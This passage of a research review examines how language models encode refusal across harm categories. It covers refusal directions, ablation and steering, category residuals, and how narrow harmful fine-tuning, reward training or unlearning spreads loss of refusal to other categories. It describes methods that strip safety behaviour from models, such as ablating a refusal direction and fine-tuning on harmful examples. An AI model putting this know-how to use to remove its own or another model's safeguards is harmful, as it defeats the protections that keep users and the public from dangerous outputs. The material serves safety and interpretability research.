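The category mattered much less in *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026). Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for violating a safety policy, much as Russinovich and colleagues did with the fake news request. They trained six versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with each version trained on a few requests from one category: criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, or violence and extremism. They then tested every version on 16 categories.

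The versions averaged about 4.6 on a 1-to-5 scale of harmful compliance and scored only slightly higher in the category they were trained on than in the others. The main exception was the version trained on privacy. Training on security risks led to broad compliance, so training on a security-related category doesn't always produce narrow spread.

As with the fake news training, scores this close to the maximum may hide differences between categories. Mushtaq and colleagues' training was more moderate. They chose versions whose general knowledge had declined only slightly, and the version of Mistral trained on physical safety still refused more than a third of requests in that category. The method probably also matters, because unlearning acts on particular refusals rather than on compliance in general.

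Privacy may be an exception because the model already complies with most privacy requests before training. Its answers would then all score about the same, so the reward would change the model little. Kabir and Tiganj don't test this, but if so, a category's starting refusal rate affects how much training on it can weaken safety in other categories.

### Uneven refusals before any retraining

Models refuse some kinds of harm more reliably than others even before anyone retrains them. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 unmodified models in *aiXamine*. In their tests of harmful output, a model's best and worst categories within a test differed by 16.8 percentage points on average. On the WildGuard test set, xAI's Grok 3 mini scored above 90 in two harm categories and below 70 in three others.

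Part of the average gap between best and worst scores is noise, which widens the gap more when there are more categories and fewer requests in each. If a model's true score were 95% in each of 14 categories, and 550 requests were divided evenly among them, its best and worst measured scores would still differ by about 12 points on average. The gaps for Grok 3 are too large to be explained this way, because WildGuard has about 150 requests per category. But WildGuard's requests use adversarial wording, so a low score may mean that the model didn't recognize the requests as harmful, rather than that it seldom refuses that kind of harm.

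*C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it takes all its requests from one dataset and scores every category the same way. Before any changes, Llama-3.1-8B refused 62% of harmful requests about hate and 42% of those about crime. Across six models and five categories, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 65%. Health, legal and sexual requests had some of the lowest rates, partly because many of them fall in a grey area.

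Models often protect privacy weakly. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, found that GPT-4.1 and the Llama models were less defensive about privacy and intellectual property than about other harms. Mistral's starting rate of 28% for privacy in Mushtaq and colleagues' tests fits this pattern.

Weaker refusals may also be easier to lose. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that a guard model, also called WildGuard, got worse in 14 of 22 categories after it was fine-tuned on the harmless Alpaca instructions. Its failure rate rose by 30 points for malware and hacking but hardly at all in several categories where it had made no errors before. This evidence is only suggestive, because a guard model screens requests and answers for harm rather than refusing requests. In Mistral, the starting rate was a poor predictor of the damage. Physical safety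 training lowered the rate by 57 points in both cybersecurity, which had started at 67%, and bias, which had started at 96.5%.

Uneven starting refusal rates are compatible with all three hypotheses, since even a single disposition may respond more strongly to some categories than to others. So if refusal rates fall by different amounts in two categories after training, that doesn't by itself show that the model stores their refusals separately.

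Yet a single disposition triggered to different degrees can't explain the Mistral results. If there were only one tendency to weaken, two versions of a model with the same cybersecurity refusal rate should have about the same rates in every other category. After unlearning, the two versions of Mistral refused 6% and 10% of cybersecurity requests, but 64% and 37% of physical safety requests. On bias, they scored 94.5% and 39.5%. The physical safety gap was wider in Qwen, whose two versions refused 10% and 13% of cybersecurity requests but 91% and 18% of physical safety requests.

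The results also count against fully separate refusal skills for each category, because unlearning physical safety refusals should then have left most cybersecurity refusals in place. They fit a shared core with category-specific parts, especially if physical safety refusals depend more on the core. The partial recovery that Mushtaq and colleagues achieved by adding retained refusals to the training fits this explanation too. But the category-specific parts need not have existed before unlearning. The CyberSecEval requests may be so uniform that a model learns during unlearning to recognise them and stop refusing them, while a single general disposition to refuse stays largely intact.

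## Does a model refuse different harms through one mechanism or many?

Language models seem to recognise different harms partly separately but to refuse them largely through one shared mechanism. The evidence comes from the activations of intact models, which have not been retrained to stop refusing. Mushtaq and colleagues' experiments did not settle whether Mistral's refusals had category-specific parts before unlearning or whether the model only learned to tell the categories apart during it, and the evidence from intact models bears on that question.

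### One direction for all refusals

The view that one direction controls refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after the instruction ended, when the model was about to answer. They then subtracted one average from the other, a calculation known as the difference of means:

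r = (1/n) Σ x(hᵢ) − (1/m) Σ x(bⱼ)

Here x(hᵢ) is the activation for the i-th of n harmful instructions, and x(bⱼ) is the activation for the j-th of m harmless ones. The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as being written in English, and keeps what differs on average. That includes harm, but can also include topic or style. This gives a candidate direction for each layer and position, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

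Ablating that direction sharply reduced each model's refusals on a test of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the models had refused before. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These results describe refusal across many harms combined. The harmful instructions came from a mix of four general datasets, and averaging over many harms tends to obscure anything specific to one of them. The researchers also reported refusal rates for the whole test rather than for each of its ten categories. If ablation had ended refusals in nine equally sized categories and left the tenth unchanged, the overall rate would still have fallen by about 90%.

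### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that refusal doesn't depend on just one direction. Instead of subtracting averages, they used optimisation to search for directions that controlled refusal with little effect on harmless requests. In models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, they found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone of this kind contains every combination

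λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. Every direction in the cone controls refusal, including all the mixtures.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers may turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the model's use of the other intact across its layers. They found several directions that passed this stricter test and still controlled refusal.

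That is good evidence against a strictly single direction, but we can learn little from it about harm categories, because the harmful requests again mixed many kinds of harm and the researchers didn't break down the results by category. Each independent direction could be a backup that helps the model refuse fraud, malware and self-harm requests alike.

### Judging harm and refusing it

A model can also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness at the last word fragment of the user's request and refusal at a different position. To separate the two, they used a test in which a researcher asks the model whether a harmless request could cause harm while adding a direction to the activations for that request. If the answer changes from no to yes, the direction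 affects the model's judgement of harm. Whether the model would refuse the request has to be measured separately. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) later adapted this test in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*.

Later studies of other models found a similar separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, at every layer of a multilingual model, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the change in activations that accompanies refusal. Harm was easiest to detect in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

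*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) draws the same distinction between parts of the network. It reports that early attention components, which bring in information from other words, make harmful and harmless requests easier to tell apart. It separately measures how much an activation supports refusal, because information about harm may not lead to refusal.

With the two separated, a model could represent each kind of harm differently and still pass them all into a single decision to refuse.

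### Harm categories in the activations

A simple classifier can identify the category of a harmful request from a model's activations. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained one on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for about 10,600 harmful requests in ten categories and tested it on 982 others. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random request from a category above one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate and averaged 0.937. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the average fell to 0.497.

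All these requests were harmful, so the classifier couldn't have succeeded by detecting harm in general, but it may have relied heavily on topic. The average score was already 0.903 at the first of the model's 28 layers, where the activations still depend mostly on the words in the request. Drug requests mention drugs, and a classifier can use those words whether or not they affect the model's refusals.

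Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, found much less separation. They trained 55 classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B, one for each of the narrow harms in the CatQA benchmark, such as employment scams or racial hate. Each classifier learned a direction that separated its own harm from harmless instructions. The researchers then stacked the 55 directions and asked how many dimensions they needed to account for 95% of the variation:

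K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

The σ's are the stack's singular values in descending order. Each measures how much of the variation lies along one dimension. K was 1 in every layer except the second to last, so the 55 directions were nearly the same.

The two results are compatible because the classifiers were used for different tasks. Howard and colleagues' classifier had to distinguish harms from each other, which requires information about each category. General information about harmfulness is enough for the task in Shah and colleagues' work, where each classifier had to distinguish one harm from harmless text.

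Shah and colleagues' evidence for a shared dimension is fairly weak. They used only ten questions per harm and ten everyday instructions for comparison, so all 55 classifiers may have learned the same difference in style between the two datasets. The classifiers averaged 90% accuracy on similar questions but 65% on questions from other datasets. New classifiers still worked after the researchers removed the original directions, so those directions didn't contain everything the model represented about each harm.

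Ablating the main shared direction didn't make Llama less safe either. Llama responded safely to 89% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests before the ablation and 91% after. If this direction represents general harm, Llama's refusals don't depend on it the way they depend on Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction.

### Comparing 11 types of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate refusal direction for each of 11 types of request. Six types concern harm or policy: hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and unsafe requests from two general datasets. Four are requests that a model can't sensibly fulfil, because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. The last type comes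 from XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals.

The researchers calculated each direction as the difference of means between 32 requests of one type and 32 harmless ones, then compared the directions by cosine similarity. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between types was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees. Directions calculated from different requests of the same type had a cosine of about 0.98, so the differences between types aren't just sampling noise.

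Two types of refused request could have directions with a cosine of 0.5 without being especially similar, because nearly all the directions start from the same harmless average. Suppose the averages for the two types and for the harmless requests are all equally far apart, so that they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start at the harmless corner are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5.

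The refusal directions for the four harm types taken from SORRY-Bench were much more alike, with cosines ranging from 0.73, between inappropriate topics and professional advice, to 0.92, between hate speech and crime. Most of the low cosines involved a type unrelated to harm. General unsafe requests and incomplete requests, for example, had a cosine of 0.13. The many distinct refusal directions therefore mostly reflect different reasons for refusing, such as danger or missing information, and are much weaker evidence of differences between harms.

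Cosines are only comparable when the directions come from the same method. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that different methods of extracting a harm direction from one model can give nearly perpendicular directions, even though each direction separates harmful from harmless requests well. Joad and colleagues used one method throughout, so their comparison between types avoids this problem.

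### Strengthening any type leads to refusal

Joad and colleagues then steered three models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, along each direction. They tested each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that it refused half of each set before steering. With strong steering, refusals rose from 50% to at least 88% for harmful requests and at least 85% for harmless ones in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. The exceptions were the direction for incomplete requests in Llama and Qwen.

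These results are nearly identical partly because models that refuse everything can't differ in how much they refuse. At a more moderate strength, the directions for harm and policy made Gemma refuse 96% to 100% of the harmless requests, but the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse only 47%. Directions for different harms still had very similar effects.

The choice of direction more clearly affected the reason the model gave for refusing. One model was steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, then asked how to steal money from an old woman. It replied that it was an AI and could not steal. In Gemma, all 25 refusals with that direction cited the model's own limitations, while all 25 with the direction for professional advice cited safety or ethics. Llama and Qwen were less consistent.

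To check whether topic caused these differences, the researchers rewrote requests to change the natural reason for refusing while keeping the topic the same, and recalculated the directions. When they rewrote unsafe requests as ones beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals that cited its limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites had little or no effect, so topic may still account for part of the difference.

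In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) measured the wording more directly. They gave Gemma-2-9B requests to reveal its hidden instructions, which it normally refuses by describing itself as a language model. Adding the direction for harmful content raised its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 word fragments, while random directions gave at most 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, so a direction can change how a model explains a refusal without changing its decision to refuse.

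### Removing one type has uneven effects

The results were much less uniform when directions were removed. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction in turn and counted how many refusals turned into answers across requests of all 11 types. In 27 of the 33 combinations, removing a single type's direction flipped less than a quarter of the refusals. In Gemma, no direction flipped more than 14.1%.

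The study seems to disagree with itself about the safety direction. The main text reports that removing it nearly eliminates refusals of harmful requests, but the main table of results gives figures of only 1.8% to 14.1%. The appendix makes clear that the study used more than one safety direction. Two of them came from the same dataset, WildGuard, with different selections of 32 requests, and their effects were very different:

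| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, ordinary selection | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Safety, curated selection | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| All 11 types pooled, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

The main table has the ordinary selection, while the text probably describes the curated one or something close to it. (Llama's figures are less certain because its test used requests that a Qwen model had refused.)

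The main table reports that a direction drawn evenly from all 11 types flips 70% to 87% of refusals, but the appendix raises doubts about those figures too. The figure for Qwen matches the curated safety direction, which doesn't use all 11 types. The figures for Llama and Gemma match the best of five pooled samples that the researchers had filtered for clear-cut refusals. Without that filtering, the pooled direction flipped only 35% to 46% of refusals on average. A single direction can still remove most refusals in all three models, but mixing the types doesn't reliably find one.

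The large gap between the two safety directions makes the weak effect of the individual types hard to interpret. If hate speech had its own refusal mechanism, removing its direction should have ended refusals of hate speech and left other refusals alone. In Gemma, removing that direction changed the model's response to only one of 163 test requests about harm and policy, which included hate speech. Because the direction didn't control even refusals of hate speech, its lack of effect on other types isn't evidence that the types have separate mechanisms.

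The curated direction provides better evidence. In Gemma, removing it flipped 96% of the refusals about harm and policy but only 25% of the refusals of incomplete, unanswerable and similar requests. In Qwen the figures were 92% and 76%, and in Llama 65% and 53%. At least in Gemma, refusals of different kinds of harmful requests share a component that refusals for other reasons mostly don't depend on.

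Khindkar and Povarova found a similar division in Gemma by removing groups of internal features. Removing the features associated with harmful content lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals to reveal hidden instructions at 100%. Removing the features associated with hidden instructions lowered refusals to reveal them to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. But they tested only 10 to 20 requests of each kind, and in many cases where the model stopped refusing to reveal hidden instructions, it gave an evasive answer instead of disclosing them. They also treated all harms as one group, so their results don't show whether refusals of fraud can be removed separately from refusals of malware.

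### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see why such different directions have similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation using a few features from a large set, here 16,384 per layer. Many of the features respond to something people can recognise, such as requests for threatening messages.

For each type of refusal, the researchers ranked Gemma's features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. They compared the top 1,000 features for each type in three layers. Hate speech and crime had 913 to 964 of these features in common, depending on the layer. The researchers describe a core of features shared by all 11 types and a tail specific to one or a few.

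The reported core of 878 to 893 features per layer is impossible, because some pairs of types share only 731 to 787. Even a core of 731 to 787 features would be large, but the length of the lists probably exaggerates its size. Only about 91 features are active at a time in one of these layers, so a list of 1,000 is likely to include many that barely distinguish refused requests from harmless ones. The types also mostly share the same harmless requests, which makes their lists more alike.

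The specific features include some for harassment, for help with crime and for transcribing audio. GPT-4 labelled each feature from the requests that activated it most, and the labels depended on which requests it was given. It labelled one feature as a response to missing attachments when given all the data, but as a response to malware and doxxing when given only the crime requests. Some features that look specific to one category may therefore be more general.

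### What remains after removing general harm

Park and colleagues tested the category-specific part directly. They used the 11 categories of CatQA and matched each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic and in a similar form. One pair asks for plans for a hidden indoor operation to grow either illegal cannabis or tomatoes. From 100 pairs per category, they calculated a harm direction v for that category, and from a mixture of all the categories they calculated a general harm direction g. They then subtracted the part of v that lies along g:

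category residual = v − (v · ĝ)ĝ, where ĝ = g/|g|

The residual is orthogonal to the general harm direction, and it can be large even when the two directions are similar. If their cosine similarity is c, the residual is √(1 − c²) times as long as the original vector, which is 44% as long when c is 0.9.

The researchers added each category's residual, the part that isn't general harm, to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B while the models processed harmless requests. The residuals for hate and adult content had the largest effects on whether the models judged the requests harmful. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the remaining five, including malware and fraud, had little or none. The order was very similar in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. So some residuals still contain information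 about harm, while others may represent little more than the topic.

The effects on refusal were less consistent across models, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the hate residual increased judgements that a request was harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests. The illegal activity residual increased judgements of harm by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1% of requests. These percentages correspond to 99 requests, so the model refused one request in the first case and seven in the second, too small a difference to rank the categories with confidence. The contrast between 60 changed judgements and one refusal is much stronger evidence that a model can judge a request harmful without refusing it.

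Qwen's hate residual is unusual, however. Within each model, the residuals that most affected judgements of harm also tended to cause the most refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. The refusal counts also depend on a list of stock phrases, so they would miss refusals worded differently.

Park and colleagues also added each residual at a single layer and measured its effect on later layers. The residual was at right angles to general harm where they added it, but later activations usually moved closer to general harm, and by more than they did with random directions. This is consistent with category-specific signals feeding into a shared representation of harm.

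### How much the decision to refuse takes into account

Reblitz-Richardson asked which of these signals refusal depends on. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and 42 matched pairs of requests that led to opposite moral judgements. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request into the other and measured how much the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgement changed. The copied part grew from one direction related to moral content to 16.

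Copying 16 directions reproduced 66% of a full swap's effect on moral judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to rely on little of the moral information that its judgements use. The result is tentative because the confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero, and OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a related test.

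In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two models, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion. GPT-OSS-20B's refusal direction aligned with harm, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the swapping experiment on it.

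None of these tests distinguishes between harm categories, but they show that even if refusal is a shared decision, models may differ in how much information they use to make it. OLMo uses only a narrow harm signal, so it should treat different harms much alike once it has recognised them. Llama uses broader information, so the kind of harm could affect its decision more.

### Why strengthening and removal give different pictures

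Strengthening a direction tests whether it is enough to cause refusal, while removing it tests whether the model can refuse without it. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a network refuses whenever its activation extends far enough in the direction of a unit vector g, and a researcher has measured a slightly different unit vector r, whose cosine with g is c. Adding αr to the activation moves it αc units along g, so any r with a positive cosine will cause refusal if α is large enough.

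Removing r from an activation that lies along g leaves 1 − c² of the original signal. If c is 0.5, 75% of the signal remains, and the model may well still refuse. If c is 0.9, only 19% remains. Even if the model has only one refusal mechanism, researchers can therefore find that strengthening any of several directions has much the same effect, while removing them has little effect.

The same pattern would appear if several routes led to a shared decision to refuse. Strengthening any one route would cause refusal, and removing one would leave the others working. Neither the similar effects of steering nor the weak effects of removal can show whether refusal is a single disposition or a mixture.

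The category residuals still change judgements of harm, and sometimes cause refusals, after the researchers have removed general harm. This is evidence for a mixture of shared and category-specific mechanisms. But removing the curated safety direction ended 65% to 96% of refusals across several kinds of harm, which is evidence that the decision to refuse is largely shared and would be hard to explain if refusal skills were entirely separate. If this account is right, damage to the shared decision could make a model comply with requests for both fraud and malware, even if it still recognised each as harmful.

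## Why does narrow training change the part that all categories share?

Training a model to comply with harmful requests in one category weakens whatever made it refuse them. Much of the same mechanism also produces refusals in other categories, and ordinary training does nothing to protect it. A simple linear model shows how this causes the weakening to spread, and why the amount of spread depends on the trained category. Experiments on retrained models broadly fit this explanation, but their results conflict on whether the models stop detecting harm or still detect it but no longer refuse.

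### A simple model of refusal

The following model is an illustration, far simpler than any real network. Suppose that a network represents a request in category A as the vector

x_A = u + v_A

where all harmful requests share u, and v_A is specific to category A and at right angles to u. A request in category B is x_B = u + v_B. The network combines each request with a vector of weights, w, to get a refusal score, w·x, and refuses when the score is high enough.

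A training step against refusing A moves the weights in the direction that lowers A's score fastest, which is −x_A. After a step of size η the weights are w − ηx_A, and the scores have changed by

A: −η(x_A·x_A) = −η(|u|² + |v_A|²)

B: −η(x_A·x_B) = −η(|u|² + v_A·v_B)

The change in B's score divided by the change in A's is therefore

(|u|² + v_A·v_B) / (|u|² + |v_A|²)

This is like the spread ratio, but for scores instead of refusal rates. The training step reduced the weight on u, so B's score falls even though the training included no requests from B.

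Suppose |u|² is 0.5 and the specific parts don't overlap, so v_A·v_B is 0. For a distinctive category A with |v_A|² = 1.0, the ratio is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. For a generic category A with |v_A|² = 0.1, it is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. A generic category has little besides u for the training to act on, so most of the change reaches other categories.

The numerator is the same whichever of the two categories is trained, but the denominator depends only on the trained one. If A is distinctive and B is generic, training on A gives a ratio of 0.33 and training on B gives 0.83. The model can therefore produce an asymmetry like the one Mushtaq and colleagues measured between cybersecurity and physical safety.

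Varied training data has the same effect as a generic category. If the data mixes ten kinds of distinctive request whose specific parts are at right angles to one another, averaging them leaves u unchanged but shrinks the squared length of the specific part from 1.0 to 0.1. The ratio for a category outside the training data then rises from 0.33 to 0.83.

Now suppose that B's score has to stay fixed. If Δw is the total change in the weights, this requires Δw·u + Δw·v_B = 0. Subtracting that from the change in A's score, Δw·u + Δw·v_A, gives

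Δw·x_A = Δw·v_A − Δw·v_B

The shared part has dropped out, so A's score can now fall only through the specific parts. Either the network puts less weight on v_A, or it puts less on u and offsets the drop in B's score by putting more on v_B. Adding retained refusals to the training data imposes roughly this constraint.

### How closely real training follows the model

In a real network, the counterpart of x_A·x_B is the similarity between two requests' gradients. A request's gradient is the change in weights that would most quickly raise the probability of a given answer to it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation in which training on one request changes the answer to another roughly in proportion to this similarity.

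Lu and colleagues studied the opposite process, in which a model learns to refuse. They trained three small models on 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The models learned to refuse most harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The gradients of the harmful requests and these harmless ones were very similar throughout training. When the researchers first trained a model to represent the two kinds of request differently, it later learned to refuse the harmful ones while refusing fewer harmless ones. Changing the similarity changed the outcome, which is good evidence that similarity causes the spread. But they measured similarity on only 25 requests of each kind and didn't compare harm categories with each other.

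Research on other tasks also gives the linear picture some support. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning often behaves like training a linear model with fixed similarities between examples, at least when the task is framed as filling in a missing word. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports, based on a small network that reads handwritten digits, that the similarity between two examples stays fairly stable during training.

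### What the simple model leaves out

Refusal usually depends on a threshold, which can hide or exaggerate the spread. In the distinctive case above, suppose that both categories start with a score of 1 and that the network refuses any request with a score above 0. When training has lowered A's score by 1.5, B's has fallen by only 0.5, so the network complies with A but still refuses B. Once A's score has fallen by more than 3, B's drops below 0 as well. The ratio of B's drop to A's is 0.33 throughout, yet the refusal rates show no spread at first and complete spread later. This may be one reason the effects of heavy reward training spread so evenly.

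Real networks also have many layers, so training can lower refusals in more than one place. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples each, then replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the original. Refusals returned abruptly once the replaced layer was deep enough. They then repeated the training with every layer up to that depth locked. Almost all explicit refusals still disappeared in all six models, although a second judge rated the answers as less harmful than after unrestricted training. In Llama-3.1-8B, locking those layers moved the depth at which refusals returned from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28.

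The similarities between requests can also change during training. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that training can weaken refusals even on data whose gradients start at right angles to those of harmful requests, which the linear model rules out. They argue that the curvature of the training objective can bend the path of training towards the weights that safety depends on. Under their assumptions, the drift into those weights grows at least as fast as the square of the training time t, and the damage grows with the square of the drift, so the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. Twice as much training could therefore do 16 times as much damage.

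The theory is meant for harmless training data, and its main proof assumes that the original model is already optimal at the safety skill. Harmful training requests share features with other harmful requests from the first training step, so curvature isn't needed to explain why training on them weakens refusals in other categories.

### Changes inside models trained on one request

Russinovich and colleagues looked for a shared change in two of the models they had trained on the fake news request. They asked Gemma-3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 varied SORRY-Bench requests from 0 to 9, before and after the training. They calculated each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. The mean rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 after the training. The retrained model rated 93% of the requests as less harmful than before and 3% as more harmful.

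Ratings fell for nearly every kind of request, as the simple model predicts when training reduces the weight on u. But the experiment included no harmless requests, so part of the fall may be a general shift towards lower numbers. The fall also seems too small to explain the loss of refusals. A mean rating of 5.96 is still in the upper half of the scale, yet the retrained models complied with most SORRY-Bench requests.

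The researchers then examined the refusal subspace of Gemma-2-9B. A subspace is like a direction but has several dimensions, in this case the four that captured most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests at one layer. The average angle between the original model's subspace and the retrained model's was 29.2 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random four-dimensional subspaces would be almost at right angles, so the new subspace still had a lot in common with the old one.

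To see how much each subspace mattered, they removed it from the model's activations while the model processed 42 harmful requests:

| Change to the activations | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Original subspace removed | 28.6% |
| Retrained model's subspace removed | 61.9% |
| Original subspace removed and retrained model's added | 47.6% |

The starting rate of 100% indicates that the test used the original model, since the retrained one had lost most of its refusals. The results show that the new subspace captures only part of what the original model uses to refuse requests, but not how the retrained model decides whether to comply.

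The rotation alone doesn't show that safety was lost. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that ordinary later training rotated a safety direction by up to 35 degrees, while classifiers that detect harmful requests stayed about as accurate. Those angles are between single directions, so they aren't directly comparable with angles between subspaces. Some of the 29 degrees may come from training of any kind, because the study that measured it had no comparison run on harmless data.

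### Recognising harm and acting on it

Gemma's lower ratings could mean that it now detects less harm, or that it detects as much as before but reports less. The second is possible because the training changed how the model answers, and a rating is an answer.

Kabir and Tiganj asked retrained models more specific questions about each harmful request: how far it violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how far it asked for usable harmful guidance. They found that versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B trained with a reward for harmful answers judged the requests much as the original models did, but still complied with them. Versions fine-tuned on examples of harmful answers did far worse at these judgements.

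The reward-trained models' judgements are hard to reconcile with Gemma's lower ratings, because both studies rewarded harmful compliance. The studies used different models, questions and training requests, and any of these could explain the difference.

Kabir and Tiganj also told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of the reward-trained Qwen's answers fell from 5.0 to 1.0, while the fine-tuned Qwen's fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. They conclude that fine-tuned models barely respond to reflection, but their Llama results don't fit this. Harmfulness fell from 5.0 to 2.7 for the reward-trained Llama and from 4.9 to 2.5 for the fine-tuned one.

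Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests while leaving its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests largely intact. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 harmful examples, after which the models complied with 97% to 98% of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. Classifiers trained on activations from the models' late layers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, with scores above 0.97 out of 1. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left their internal signal of harmfulness largely unchanged.

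A fine-tuned model can fail to report that a request is harmful even though its activations still contain that information. Some of this failure may occur because the model has become worse at answering questions of any kind. Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned Llama fell from 73.9% to 42.4% on a test of easy science questions. For both reasons, a self-reported rating can't establish that a model has stopped recognising harm.

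The classifier results aren't conclusive either, because harmful requests tend to use different words from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on the original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the retrained model. It scored between 0.75 and 0.995 across the six models. But similar classifiers scored 0.91 to 0.94 on base models, which had no safety training, and a classifier that used only the words of the requests scored about 0.84. Much of the information that survives fine-tuning may therefore be knowledge the models had before they learned to refuse.

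Lee and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifted the classifier's scores much more than it changed their order. Harmful requests still mostly scored higher than harmless ones, but in 49 of 72 tests the classifier's accuracy at the original cut-off was 60% or lower. The fall in Gemma's ratings may be a similar shift, since the ratings of nearly all the requests moved in the same direction. If refusal depends on a fixed threshold, such a shift could end refusals in every category without erasing the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

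An online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers a related explanation. Fine-tuning may mostly change surface signals of refusal, which categories share, and leave representations of harmfulness, which vary more between categories, largely unchanged. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and it fits their results and those of Tian and colleagues. It fits Gemma's lower ratings less well, unless those ratings reflect a change in how the model answers.

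### The first few words of an answer

Safety training may itself create a weak point that all categories share. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answers, which they call shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

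The researchers also tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who start to refuse usually go on refusing. Safety training can therefore produce refusals by changing little more than the opening words of the model's answers.

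In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why training would take this shortcut. The model learns little from a word it already expects. They prove that if the base model gives the next word of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that point is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant that depends on the network. For a probability above 0.98, the gradient is smaller than 0.2C.

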